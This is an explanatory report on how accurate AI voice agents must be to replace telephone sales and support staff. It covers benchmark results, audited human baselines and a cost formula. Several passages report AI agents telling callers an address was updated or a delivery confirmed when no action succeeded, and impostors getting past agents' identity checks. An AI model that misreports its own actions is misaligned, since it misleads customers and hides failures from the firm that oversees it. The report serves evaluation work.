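# Replacing Telephone Sales and Support Staff with AI: How Accurate It Must Be and How to Tell

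## What telephone sales and support staff do, and how AI systems take their calls

Telephone staff do two broad jobs, both by phone or live chat. Telesupport is helping a firm's existing customers, for example with a bill, an order or a fault. Telesales is selling, either to people who contact the firm or to people the firm calls. Much of this work happens in call centres, which the industry now prefers to call contact centres because the staff often answer emails and messages too.

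Firms increasingly give part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that talks with the customer and can look up and change the firm's records. Older phone menus could route a caller or read out a balance, while an AI agent can listen to a rambling complaint, find the order and issue the refund. An agent can replace staff without being perfect, because staff make mistakes too. Roughly, it is good enough once its mistakes and running costs together leave the firm no worse off than the mistakes and wages of its staff. This threshold depends heavily on the kind of call.

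### What counts as success on each kind of call

| Kind of contact | What success means | A mistake that can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | The answer is true and complete enough to act on | A wrong deadline, stated with confidence |
| Changing a record | The right change, and no other, is in the firm's system | The new address goes on the wrong order |
| Solving a fault | The fault is gone and stays gone | A restart that helps for an hour |
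| Handling a complaint | The customer gets what the rules and the law allow, with an explanation | A refund that never goes through |
| Selling to someone who rang | A sale that suits the caller, on terms the firm really offers | A discount that does not exist |
| Selling to someone the firm rang | A sale the customer keeps, or a clear no | A vague "maybe" that goes down as a yes |
| Collecting a debt | The right person agrees a payment they can afford, and makes it | A talk about the debt with the debtor's brother |

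Some of these outcomes are much easier to check than others. If a customer asks to move a delivery, the new date is either in the system or it isn't. Tests of AI agents rely on this kind of check. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated calls from the AI-agent vendor Sierra and Princeton University, scores a call mainly by comparing the database at the end with the one that a correct call would have left. Answers to questions are harder to check because they don't change the database. If an AI agent tells a caller that she has 30 days to return a coat when she has 14, the firm's records will look correct until she tries to return it after the deadline. Sales take even longer to judge, because the customer can cancel later.

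A call can also succeed without ending in a yes, whether the firm receives the call or makes it. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), which the testing company Veris AI built from simulated calls to a fictional bank, counts a call as correct when the AI agent refuses a caller who fails the identity check. In one scenario in *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a test by the voice-AI vendor Smallest AI, the agent rings a dairy farmer to ask how much milk she will supply that evening. Her cow is ill and she will supply none, so the agent should record a zero and the reason, without pressing her.

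Real calls also mix different kinds of request. Many shop calls in τ-Voice combine a return with an exchange or a cancellation, and some simulated customers change their minds partway through.

### One billing call, step by step

Suppose a customer rings her broadband company about a $60 charge for an engineer's visit that never took place. The company lets its AI agent refund a visit charge of up to $100 if the engineer's log shows no visit, and sends anything else to staff.

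Speech recognition turns the caller's words into text, and another component, voice activity detection, guesses from the pauses when she has finished talking. Speech recognition can turn "sixty" into "sixteen". Voice activity detection can mistake a pause for breath for the end of her turn, so the AI agent hears "I got charged for a visit" and starts explaining visit charges before she reaches "that nobody made". Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, ran a simulated billing line at Carnegie Mellon University. For one language model, they changed only how long the system waited before it treated the caller as finished. Increasing the wait from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds nearly doubled the share of calls that went cleanly. A longer wait also delays replies, and Baali and Raj fail any call with a reply more than three seconds late. A third of the failed calls in their test failed only on timing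 faults, which a written transcript does not show.

Next the AI agent has to establish who is calling, for example by asking for a name and account number and looking for a match. If it makes an error, it may turn away the real customer or open the account to somebody else. Ray and colleagues reviewed failed calls by hand and found that this step was the main bottleneck. AI agents misheard names and email addresses even when callers spelled them out letter by letter, and the call could then go no further. Baali and Raj found that impostors obtained a change or account details 40 times across 13 versions of one AI agent, several of which ran on small or already outdated language models. The same versions refused the genuine account holder twice. Some of the AI agents that Meyer and colleagues tested correctly refused an unverified caller but then told the caller which detail had failed to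 match, which could help an impostor.

Once the caller is identified, the language model reads the conversation so far, the customer's record and the firm's written instructions, and decides what to do. The instructions can be long, with a median of about 31,000 characters in MTVA-Bench, or roughly ten pages. On the $60 charge, the model could wrongly refuse the refund under a rule for appointments the customer missed, or believe her without checking the engineer's log. AI agents tend to skip steps when a caller pushes. The fictional bank in VAmoS Bench requires an offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, and when the caller demanded a replacement without the freeze, the AI agents got 1 call in 33 right. Mistakes about policy can also cost the firm money. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares,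 according to *Automating Call Centers with AI*, a feature in *Communications of the ACM*.

The language model then issues a tool call, a structured request to the company's billing system, for example to refund a $60 charge to a particular account. Picking the right tool is the easy part. Six of the seven language models that Mishra and colleagues compared did so about equally often, but their overall scores differed widely, mostly because of the values in the request, the order of the actions, broken rules and what the model said around them. In their opening example, speech recognition garbles one digit of a tracking number on a call to a courier company. The language model picks the correct tool for moving a delivery but sends it the garbled number before the caller has agreed to the new date. It gets an error back, yet tells the caller that everything is confirmed.

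*Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), points out that choosing a tool is different from running it, and that running it does not prove the record changed as intended. An AI agent can catch a failed refund by checking the bill again afterward, but not if it assumes the refund worked. Speech adds another difficulty, because a caller may correct herself ("the March bill, no, sorry, April") after the agent has already sent the request.

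The AI agent now tells the customer what it has done, and this is where the worst errors go unnoticed. In one of the τ-Voice calls, the AI agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having made any tool call. Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 such mismatches between what an AI agent said and what it did, spread over 10 of the 11 AI agents they tested. These were only about 2% of all the failures the grader marked, but the count was deliberately conservative and the caller has no way to see the problem. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) point out in *EVA-Bench*, a test by the software company ServiceNow, that a caller who hears a misread confirmation code also cannot tell from the conversation that it is wrong. These are unnoticed errors, meaning wrong answers or actions that neither the AI agent nor the customer spots during the contact.

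On some calls, the last step is the handover, when the AI agent passes the call to a member of staff. In this example, it should do so if the engineer's log is missing or if the customer wants compensation beyond the $60. The AI agent can hand over too late, after ten minutes without progress, or never. It can also hand over too readily, and then the firm pays for both the AI agent and the staff. If the AI agent passes on no notes, the customer has to start again, which is a common complaint about call centres.

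### A chain of models, or one model

A chain of programs, called a cascade, handles the broadband call above. One program turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it out. Most voice AI agents work this way, according to Mishra and colleagues. The alternative is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in and produces sound by itself.

The main advantage of a chain is that a firm can read the text passed between stages, see whether an error came from speech recognition or the language model, and replace the weak part. Xu and colleagues list the disadvantages: delays that add up, errors that pass from one stage to the next, and the loss of information that text does not carry, such as a worried tone or two people talking at once. A speech-to-speech model can keep those cues and has fewer stages to add delay, but its decisions are harder to inspect.

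Chains and speech models also make different mistakes. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives an example with heavy background noise in which a chain transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down" and got both the object and the action wrong. In another example, the speech model identified the type of request correctly but put "rock" where the speaker had said "rap". On a billing call, a mistake like the second might mean issuing a refund as asked but for the wrong month's bill.

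Bogavelli and colleagues compared the designs over many simulated calls. A French accent lowered the chains' task completion rate by an average of 10 percentage points but made no significant difference to the accuracy of the speech-to-speech models. The most accurate chains took more than five seconds to answer when they had to use a tool. The share of conversations in which the system broke policy was about 25 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models than for the other systems. This may overstate the difference, because a system that gets stuck early has fewer chances to break a rule. The comparison included only three speech-to-speech models, so the results are tentative evidence about the designs.

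OpenAI now sells a design in between, described in its developer guide, *Voice agents*. A live voice model listens and speaks at the same time while a separate model in the background does the reasoning and the tool calls. *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*, OpenAI's announcement, names customer support by phone as one use and GPT-6 Astra as a possible background model. A firm can thus use a much stronger language model without leaving the caller in silence. The design also creates a new risk that the voice model will state things before they are confirmed, and the guide tells developers to check that spoken confirmations match completed actions.

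The test results are therefore somewhat dated. Meyer and colleagues, for instance, used the small model GPT-4.1 mini in six of their seven chains, so a firm building an AI agent in December 2026 could probably get better results. The kinds of error seem more likely to persist than the error rates.

### Helping staff, taking some contacts, replacing staff

An AI system can assist staff during a call or handle the contact itself. The *Communications of the ACM* feature describes systems that assist by transcribing the call, gathering background on the customer and suggesting what to do next. The member of staff still talks and decides, so a bad suggestion does harm only if they follow it. In the other arrangement, an AI agent handles some contacts from start to finish, typically short and predictable ones such as password resets and account balances, and staff take the rest. *Autonomous Resolution*,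 a page of definitions from the vendor Intercom, distinguishes the two by whether a person or the AI agent carries out the action.

A firm replaces staff when it uses the hours that an AI agent frees to employ fewer people. It can answer more calls instead, and something like that happened at the US Social Security Administration (SSA). According to *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), an audit by the agency's inspector general, automated services handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the 2025 fiscal year, up from about 300,000, and the agency served 65% more callers. Vendors still expect AI to replace staff. Matthias Goehler of Zendesk, which sells such systems, told *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 that AI could replace 80% of the people who answer messages and emails within a year or two, and 80% of those who answer phones within three to five years.

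A firm needs more accurate AI the closer it gets to replacing its staff, because each step removes a check. A member of staff who reads the AI's suggestion can stop a wrong refund before it goes out. A firm that has let most of its staff go has fewer people to notice the wrong refund or take the calls that the AI hands over.

### Resolved, contained, accurate, satisfied

Resolution means that the customer's problem was solved, so no further contact about it was needed. Containment means only that the contact ended without the customer reaching a person. Accuracy means that what the AI agent said and did was correct, and satisfaction is how satisfied the customer reports being. The $60 call shows how much these measures can differ.

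| What the AI agent does | Contained | Accurate | Resolved | Customer satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds the $60 and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Says it has refunded the $60, but no refund goes through | Yes | No | No | Yes, until the next bill |
| Explains, truthfully, that only staff can help and asks her to ring on Monday | Yes | Yes | No | Unlikely |
| Finds proof that the engineer came, and explains why the charge stands | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she accepts it | Perhaps not |
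| Hands over to staff, who make the refund | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The false refund in the second row is the most worrying case because, on the day, it scores as well as the real one on containment and satisfaction. Repeat contact can reveal it, when the customer comes back about the same problem within a set time, such as seven days. In *Your contact center AI is succeeding, but are your customers still suffering?*, the trade site CX Network suggests counting "contained" customers who ring again within 48 or 72 hours. That is a sensible start, but the window has to fit the problem, and this customer will not ring until her next bill arrives, perhaps four weeks later. Even a long window misses customers who give up and pay, or who change company.

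Definitions also vary between sellers. Meyer and colleagues use "containment" for calls that the AI agent resolves without a handover, which combines two of the columns above. Intercom distinguishes a "hard" resolution, which the customer confirms, from a "soft" one, which the system records when the customer leaves without asking for more help. A user of its AI agent, Fin, objected in a forum post, *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), that a customer who stops replying may still have the problem, and that even a customer who confirms may later find that the answer was wrong. A firm comparing vendors' "resolution rates" should first ask which definition each vendor uses.

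Public bodies, which don't sell AI agents, have had the same problem. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the watchdog inside the US tax authority (the IRS), asks for a measure of whether chatbots and voicebots resolve the taxpayer's issue. The IRS answered that its surveys already ask users whether the bot helped, and the watchdog replied that satisfaction surveys do not show why a contact failed. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA, 2026) found that the IRS had expanded the chat service in its debt-collection arm with no performance measures and unreliable data.

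In the 2025 fiscal year, 87% of SSA callers who answered a survey after their call said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. Callers who get only automated service never receive that survey, according to the SSA's inspector general, so the 87% covers only people who spoke to an employee. The inspector general's audit gives no comparable figure for the 2.9 million calls a month that automation handled.

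## Measuring how accurate human staff are

An AI agent that gets 85% of billing calls right may be better or worse than the staff it would replace. Most firms have only a rough idea of how often their staff get these calls right. To find out, a firm has to measure its human baseline, which is how well its own staff perform on the same kind of contact.

Canada's tax helpline shows why perfection is the wrong standard. *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2025) reports that auditors who called with general questions about personal tax got accurate answers only 17% of the time. The auditors also scored recordings of real calls about people's own tax accounts, and found that staff were accurate 93% of the time. An AI agent that was right 85% of the time on both kinds of call would be far more accurate than staff on the first and less accurate on the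 second, but a firm that required perfection would reject it for both.

Firms seldom publish accuracy figures for their telephone staff. Outside auditors publish them for public helplines, so the best evidence comes from tax, pension and health-insurance lines. These lines deal with harder rules than a shop's returns policy, so a firm's own staff may score differently, but the firm can still copy the auditors' methods.

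### Test calls with known answers

In a test call, the caller poses as a customer and asks a question whose answer the tester already knows. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 420 such calls in July 2004 to 1-800-MEDICARE, the helpline for the health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans. The design, described in GAO's *Medicare* (2004), is still a good one to copy, though the results are out of date. The auditors wrote 20 questions based on the 100 most common topics and confirmed the answers with the agency that runs Medicare. They picked six of the questions and asked each one 70 times, at random times that followed the usual pattern of calls. The agency knew that test calls were coming, but not when they would come or which questions the auditors would ask.

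Staff gave an accurate answer on 61% of the calls and an inaccurate one on 29%. On the other 10%, the caller got no answer, usually because the call reached a closed office or the line went dead.

Accuracy depended heavily on the question. Staff were right 81% of the time on whether someone with private top-up insurance could also have a drug discount card, and 20% of the time on whether a woman with three sources of income qualified for a $600 credit. The agency expected staff to find a written script and answer from it. The first question needed one script, but the second needed two, and most staff seemed to stop after one. Some did not understand what they were reading. Medicare would pay for a power wheelchair only if the patient had enough "trunk strength", meaning upper-body strength, but one staff member said the patient's car needed enough trunk space for the wheelchair.

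In the Canadian test, auditors made 167 calls between February and May 2025 and asked up to five general questions on each. Staff were accurate 17% of the time on personal tax, 56% on benefits and 54% on business tax. The Canada Revenue Agency (2025) replied, in *Contact centre accuracy and service representatives training*, that the 17% came from only 50 calls and that general enquiries make up about a fifth of the calls it receives. Its own monitoring of more than 100,000 recordings a year put accuracy at 92%.

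Both of the agency's points are fair, but they don't fully explain the gap. If a fifth of personal-tax calls are general, and staff answer 17% of those and 93% of the rest correctly, they are right on about 78% of calls. The gap may be smaller than this suggests, because test callers choose their own questions. In the recordings of real calls, staff were accurate on 50% of general personal-tax enquiries. Some real callers want only another department's contact details, while the auditors asked only about tax.

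The auditors also asked Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, six questions, and it got two right. Other public AI tools got five right. Six questions are too few to show whether any of these tools does better than staff, but a firm could compare its staff and its AI agent fairly by asking both the same set of questions many times.

Another weakness of test calls is that the customers are invented. When GAO published another critical test of the Medicare line in 2006, the White House (2006) objected that the callers were not real beneficiaries. In a separate release, the White House cited Medicare's own monitoring, which scored a random sample of hundreds of real calls each month and found 93% accurate. Invented customers have no accounts, so these tests leave out most of what a billing line does. A private firm can avoid this by creating test accounts in its live system, each with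 a wrong charge or a late order for staff to resolve.

### Scoring recorded calls

Recordings show real customers with real problems, but the scorer has to work out the right answer to each call. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recordings from five IRS phone lines, drawn from almost 3.8 million calls between February and May 2025. Staff gave inaccurate information on 14 of the 200 calls, or 7%. Service fell short of the IRS's standard on 52 calls, or 26%. The most common faults were calls that dropped, ended early or never reached the promised transfer (22 calls) and long holds (20 calls).

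The auditors sampled a similar number of calls from lines of very different sizes, so these figures don't represent all callers equally. A quarter of the sample came from a line with 2% of the traffic. When TIGTA projected the results to all callers, it estimated the rate of poor service at about 28% instead of 26%, with a 95% confidence range of about 21% to 48% for the busier group of lines. The 93% accuracy rate is based on an unweighted count of 14 inaccurate answers, so it describes the 200 sampled calls better than it describes IRS callers in general.

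In older IRS figures, which GAO quoted in its Medicare report, accuracy on tax-law questions rose from 79% in 2001 to 85% a year later, and accuracy on questions about people's own tax returns rose from 88% to 91%. The 2025 figure is best compared with the 91%, since the five lines deal mostly with people's own accounts and letters. The two figures come from different reviews, so their similarity is only suggestive.

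A scorer who only listens to a call can miss a lot. The contractor that ran most of the Medicare line in 2004 had its scorers watch the staff member's screen too, so they could see which script was open. On a billing call, the screen would also show whether the staff member entered the refund they told the customer about.

### Checking records and counting repeat contacts

A call recording doesn't show what happens after the call, even if it includes the staff member's screen. The SSA Office of the Inspector General (2023), in *Controls over the Social Security Administration's National 800-number Service*, looked at 230 requests that telephone staff had sent to other parts of the agency, as they do when they cannot finish a job themselves. Staff there could close a request without doing the work, and some callers had to ring repeatedly about the same problem. A scorer who heard only the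 first call might have found nothing wrong with it.

A firm can catch such cases by selecting calls on which staff promised something and checking the customer's record a week or two later. Simulated tests of AI agents use the same kind of check, and a firm that checks either its staff or its AI this way should check both.

Counting repeat contacts reveals some of the errors that nobody thought to check for, such as advice that turned out to be wrong. It is also easy, since the firm already logs who calls. However, staff don't cause all repeat contacts. A customer may call again because the courier lost the parcel twice. The Canadian auditors thought that people who gave up waiting, and so had not spoken to anybody, may have added to the number of repeat calls. Counting only customers who reached a member of staff excludes those calls.

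Few official figures exist on how often staff solve a problem at the first contact. The 87% that SSA OIG reported comes from a survey, so it measures only what callers believed when they hung up.

### How the definition moves the number

Auditors can score the same helpline, and sometimes the same calls, and get very different rates depending on what they count.

| Helpline | More generous measure | Stricter measure |
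|---|---|---|
| Medicare test calls, 2004 (history) | Accurate, out of calls that got any answer: 68% | Accurate, out of all calls: 61% |
| Social Security, 2003 fiscal year (history) | Issues that could affect a payment, handled correctly: 95.9% | Other issues, handled by the rules: 85.1% |
| IRS recordings, 2025 | No inaccurate information: 93% | No fault in service of any kind: 74% |
| Canadian business-tax calls, 2025 audit | Accurate: 90% | Complete: 50% |

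The biggest gap between accuracy estimates in the Medicare evidence came from the scoring form. In April 2004 a consultant made 49 test calls, using a written list of what each answer had to contain, and found that staff answered between 39% and 69% of questions accurately. That month the helpline's monitors, using a general checklist, reported about 94% accuracy. The checklist had no specific criteria for accuracy, and a call could pass if the answer was true but incomplete.

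Medicare's managers argued that an incomplete answer is not inaccurate. GAO replied that for four of its six questions a correct answer had only one element, so answers to those could not be incomplete. For the wheelchair question, a correct answer had to say that a doctor must prescribe the chair and that the patient pays part of the cost. The patient's share was at least $1,000. Leaving out the patient's share would mislead a caller who has asked whether Medicare pays, so GAO's position seems right for that question. The same standard would be too strict for a caller who only wants to know whether a parcel has left the warehouse.

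GAO also tested the lines that answer doctors' offices and other medical providers, and staff scored very low when answers had to be both correct and complete. In 2002, 85% of the answers to 61 test calls were incorrect or incomplete, according to GAO's *Medicare* report on providers' calls. In 2004, GAO asked 300 policy questions and judged 4% of the answers correct and complete, as the trade site Route Fifty (2004) reported in *Study: Medicare call centers fumble policy questions*. These are the hardest questions in any of the audits, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurately staff would handle a change of address.

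SSA's approach is the most useful for a firm because it separates errors by their effect on the caller. Payment errors could harm a caller's payment or eligibility. Service errors fail to meet the caller's need, cause inconvenience or create unnecessary work. A third rate covers whether staff identified the caller properly before giving out personal information. GAO's 2005 review of the 800 number describes a service error in which a widow rang to report her husband's death and stop his retirement payments. The member of staff took the report and told her to return the next payment, which may have been correct, but never checked whether she could claim benefits on his record.

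Until SSA began measuring identity checks separately, it counted mistakes in them as service errors. In 2003 these mistakes made up 28% of service errors, and without them service accuracy would have been 89.2% instead of 85.1%. The comparable figure for the 2012 fiscal year was 92.2%, with 98.4% for payments and 94.5% for identity checks, according to SSA text reposted by the law firm Greeman Toomey. So the line probably improved, but comparing the published 85.1% with the 92.2% makes the improvement look more than twice as large as it was.

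### How much scorers disagree

The people who score calls make mistakes too. The SSA inspectors replayed 200 calls that the agency's managers had already scored. The managers had found no errors in 177 of them, but the inspectors found errors in seven of those. Three had wrong or badly handled answers, and four had breaches of the rules on personal information. SSA looked again and agreed with the inspectors on all seven.

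If those seven were the only disagreements, the two sets of scorers agreed on 193 calls, or 96.5%. Most calls have no error, so the scorers would agree on most of them by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), corrects for this, where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. Here c is the chance that both find no error plus the chance that both find one, which is 0.885 × 0.85 + 0.115 × 0.15, or about 0.77. Kappa is therefore about 0.85, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But the inspectors reviewed the managers' comments as well as the calls, and two scorers working separately might well agree less often.

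The managers found no error in 7 of the 30 calls where the inspectors found one, almost a quarter. Counting those 7 calls raised the error rate from 11.5% to 15%. Firms will often want to detect a difference of that size between staff and AI agents.

Canada's auditors found the same leniency when they rechecked 51 of the tax agency's own scores. The agency's scorers had rated every business tax call accurate and complete, while the auditors rated 90% accurate and 50% complete. These percentages come from few calls, since the 51 scores covered three subjects. One scorer had marked a call accurate after checking a single answer, but the other answers were wrong.

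In both cases the in-house scorers were more generous. A firm that used managers' routine scores for its staff and a strict simulated test for its AI agent would overstate its staff's accuracy. If an AI vendor scored its own system, the comparison could instead favor the AI.

### How much staff differ

Different groups of staff in one organisation can have very different baselines. In the 2012 fiscal year, SSA's call-centre staff identified callers properly 94.5% of the time, while staff answering phones in its local offices did so 67.1% of the time. The two groups were within two percentage points of each other on payments and service. An average across all staff and skills would have hidden the large difference in identifying callers.

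The mix of staff can also change after a firm has measured their accuracy. In July 2025 SSA began to assign people from its local offices to the 800 number, about 1,000 of them a day. It is unclear whether they still check identity less carefully than call-centre staff, but a baseline from June would not have reflected the mix of staff answering calls in August.

There is less evidence on how experience affects accuracy. IRS managers told TIGTA that staff give wrong answers when they ignore the manual or lack the training or experience for complex problems, and they blamed high turnover for recurring faults. SSA's 2005 guidance set no limit on how many calls supervisors could monitor for first-year staff and recommended up to five a month for others. Both reflect managers' beliefs about new staff, not measurements of their accuracy. The Medicare test is a counterexample. Many of the staff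 on the line in July 2004 were recent recruits trained specifically on how to pick a drug discount card, and the line answered that question accurately 76% of the time, its second-best result.

Staff also do what their employer rewards. In Canada, accuracy and completeness made up 9% of a telephone worker's performance score, while keeping to schedule and finishing calls quickly made up 45%. So a low baseline may be partly the employer's doing, and a firm could raise it without buying an AI agent. The IRS gained its six points on tax-law questions in one year by finding out which questions staff got wrong and retraining the people who needed it. A firm considering an AI agent should estimate how much the same money would improve its staff's accuracy.

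### Getting a baseline for each type of call

A firm can combine these methods in the following way.

1. Sort a few months of calls by type, such as billing, faults and cancellations, and count how many there are of each. Keep general questions apart from questions about a customer's own account, since Canadian staff were so much better at the second.

2. Before anyone listens to a call, write down what a fully correct one contains for each type, including the statements the customer must hear and the changes that must be in the record. List the errors that count as harmful, such as a refund to the wrong account. Someone who knows the rules but doesn't manage the staff should confirm the list.

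3. Draw a random sample of recordings of each type, across all shifts and sites. Leave in the calls that dropped or went to the wrong department, because those customers got no answer. If the sample takes the same number from large and small types, weight the results before combining them.

4. Have two people score each call separately, with the screen recording if there is one, and let a third settle the differences. SSA's monitors filled in a coded form for every call and a written report for each one that staff had handled wrongly, according to an older audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General. Codes make it possible to see which questions go wrong most often. Publish the scorers' agreement, as kappa, beside the result.

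5. Go back to the customer's record after a week or two to see whether the promised refund, visit or change took place, and count repeat contacts over a window that suits the problem.

6. Add test calls for situations that are rare in the recordings but expensive, such as an impostor who asks for account details. Use test accounts, and tell staff that such calls happen but not when.

7. Report the share of calls that were fully correct and the share with a harmful error for each type, each with its margin of error. Repeat the exercise when the staff, the products or the rules change, and keep the same scorers and forms for the AI agent.

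Suppose the broadband company scores 200 billing calls. Staff get 170 fully right, make a harmless omission in 24, and make a harmful error in 6. The company's baseline is 85% fully correct, give or take five percentage points, and 3% harmful. The true harmful rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. That range is so wide that the company would need to score many more calls before it could say that an AI agent makes fewer harmful errors.

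## Working out how accurate the AI must be

The broadband company's scorers found a harmful error in about 3% of the billing calls that staff handled, but the sample was small, so the true rate could be 6%. An AI agent can make harmful errors more often than staff and still save the company money, because each of its calls costs much less. But if its errors cost more than the staff's, it may have to make far fewer of them. A firm can calculate its accuracy threshold, which is the lowest accuracy at which using the AI agent is no worse for the firm than using staff.

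### The cost of a call with and without the AI agent

Suppose a call that staff handle costs the firm h, mostly in wages. Staff make a harmful error on a share e_H of calls, and each error costs the firm L_H on average. The average cost of a staff call is then

h + e_H·L_H

Now suppose the AI agent answers every call first. Each attempt costs a, whether or not it succeeds. The AI agent hands over a share f of calls, and each handover costs an extra k, for example for the minutes that staff spend reading the notes and calming the customer. Staff then handle the call at their usual cost and with their usual errors. The AI agent keeps the other calls, a share 1 − f. On a share e_A of the calls it keeps, it makes a harmful error that nobody notices during the call, at a cost of L_A. The average cost of a call is now

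a + f·(k + h + e_H·L_H) + (1 − f)·e_A·L_A

Using the AI agent first is cheaper when the second amount is smaller than the first. Rearranging gives the highest error rate the firm can accept:

e_A < [h + e_H·L_H − (a + f·k)/(1 − f)] / L_A

The accuracy threshold is 100% minus that rate. The term (a + f·k)/(1 − f) is the firm's total spending on running the AI agent, including failed attempts and handovers, divided by the number of calls the AI agent keeps.

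For example, if h = $5, a = $0.50, f = 30%, k = $2 and e_H = 5%, the AI agent costs ($0.50 + 0.3 × $2)/0.7, or $1.57, per kept call. The limit depends mainly on what an error costs.

| Cost of a staff error | Cost of an AI error | Highest acceptable AI error rate | Accuracy threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| $500 | $500 | 5.7% | 94.3% |
| $500 | $1,500 | 1.9% | 98.1% |

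When a staff error and an AI error both cost the same amount L, the formula simplifies to

e_A < e_H + [h − (a + f·k)/(1 − f)] / L

The AI agent's error rate can exceed the staff error rate by an allowance for the money it saves. It saves $5 − $1.57 = $3.43 per kept call. Dividing that by the cost of an error gives an allowance of 17 percentage points for a $20 error and 0.7 points for a $500 error. When errors are expensive, the limit for the AI agent is only slightly above the staff error rate, and any uncertainty about the staff rate carries over to the limit. With $500 errors, the limit is 1.7% if the true staff rate is 1%, and 6.7% if it is 6%.

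The right e_H is the staff's error rate on the calls that the AI agent keeps, which will usually be the easier ones. Staff take the handed-over calls with or without the AI agent, so their errors on those calls cancel out. Suppose staff err on 5% of all calls, but on 3% of the kind the AI agent keeps and nearly 10% of the kind it hands over. If each error costs $500, the limit on the AI agent's error rate is 3.7%, not the 5.7% that the overall staff average would give. A firm that used the overall average would accept an AI agent that errs on 5% of the calls it keeps, and would lose money.

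A firm that doesn't know what an error costs can instead work out how much an error would have to cost to cancel the saving from AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) proposes this "break-even defect cost" for AI tools in general, calculated as the saving per task divided by the extra errors per task. Suppose the AI agent errs on 10% of the calls it keeps, where staff would err on 5%. It saves $3.43 and adds 0.05 errors per call, so it saves money overall as long as an error costs less than about $69. Many managers who don't know what a wrong refund costs could still judge whether it costs more than $69.

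### Which calls the AI agent should keep

An AI agent can be accurate enough on average and still keep calls it should hand over. According to *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), an AI system should act on a case only if its chance of being right is above 1 − (cost of handing over / cost of an error). The paper counts only labour in the cost of handing over, but a firm should add the expected cost of staff errors, which makes the total k + h + e_H·L_H. With the figures above, a handover costs $8 when an error costs $20, so the AI agent should keep a call if it is at least 60% likely to get it right. When an error costs $500, a handover costs $32 and the threshold rises to about 94%.

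An AI agent that hands over more calls should make fewer errors on the rest, so f and e_A are not independent. Suppose a vendor offers two settings of the same AI agent. One setting hands over 30% of calls and makes errors on 5% of those it keeps, while the other hands over 50% and makes errors on 2%.

| Average cost per call | Staff only | Eager setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors cost $20 | $6.00 | $3.60 | $4.70 |
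| Errors cost $500 | $30.00 | $27.60 | $21.50 |

Both settings beat staff in both rows, but a firm that picked the one with the higher containment would give up about $6 a call when errors are expensive. The calculation works only if the AI agent can identify the calls it is likely to get wrong, which is doubtful. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

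### Replacing the guesses with published costs

The $0.50 figure for an AI call looks reasonable. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, ran 14 voice AI agents on simulated calls to an electricity company's billing line. The agents' average costs ranged from $0.05 to $0.63 a call, and the three that completed the most calls cost about $0.20 a call. These figures exclude the phone line, hosting, and each call's share of the cost of building and maintaining the system.

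The price may not stay this low. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecasts that by 2030 AI will cost more than $3 per resolved contact, which is more than many offshore staff cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI vendors to stop subsidising their prices, and firms to use AI for harder work that takes more computing. The $3 figure is far above what Meyer and colleagues measured, but a vendor's price covers much more than running the model. The forecast is still useful as a stress test.

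| Assumptions | $20 errors | $500 errors | $500 staff errors, $1,500 AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 22.1% | 5.7% | 1.9% |
| AI costs $0.20 a call | 24.3% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| AI hands over 50% of calls | 15.0% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| AI costs $3 per kept call | 10.7% | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| AI costs $3 per kept call, staff cost $3 per call | 0.7% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

Running costs hardly affect the highest acceptable error rate when errors are expensive, but almost entirely determine it when errors are cheap. In the last row, the AI agent no longer saves any money once the firm has paid for the handovers, so it has to be more accurate than staff to be worth using. With the original prices, the same happens if the AI agent hands over more than 64% of calls.

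A firm should therefore seldom choose a weaker model to save on running costs. When an error costs $500, doubling the price of an AI call from $0.50 to $1 is worthwhile if it cuts unnoticed errors by 0.15 percentage points. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) compared six language models on difficult mathematics problems and reached a similar conclusion. The slower models, which reason before they answer, were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. Adding a cost of $10 for each minute of waiting raised that threshold to $10 a mistake. The second result is closer to a phone call, where the customer hears every delay, but most mistakes on a billing line also cost more than $10.

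### What an error costs

L_H and L_A are the hardest figures to find. *Queue & AI* (2026), a study of how AI affects workloads, lists the later consequences of an error missed during the call: correction, escalation, customer complaints, legal exposure and audit work. The team that takes the calls often has to handle these too.

A firm can estimate the cost of an error by listing its possible consequences, multiplying the cost of each by its probability, and adding the results. For example, suppose the AI agent promises refunds that are never made. If 60% of the affected customers call again at $5 a call, one in 20 makes a formal complaint that costs $100 to handle, and one in 50 leaves, losing the firm $600 in future profit, the average cost is $3 + $5 + $12, or $20 per error. If one in 10 left, an error would cost $68, and the AI agent's maximum acceptable error rate would fall from 22%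 to 10%.

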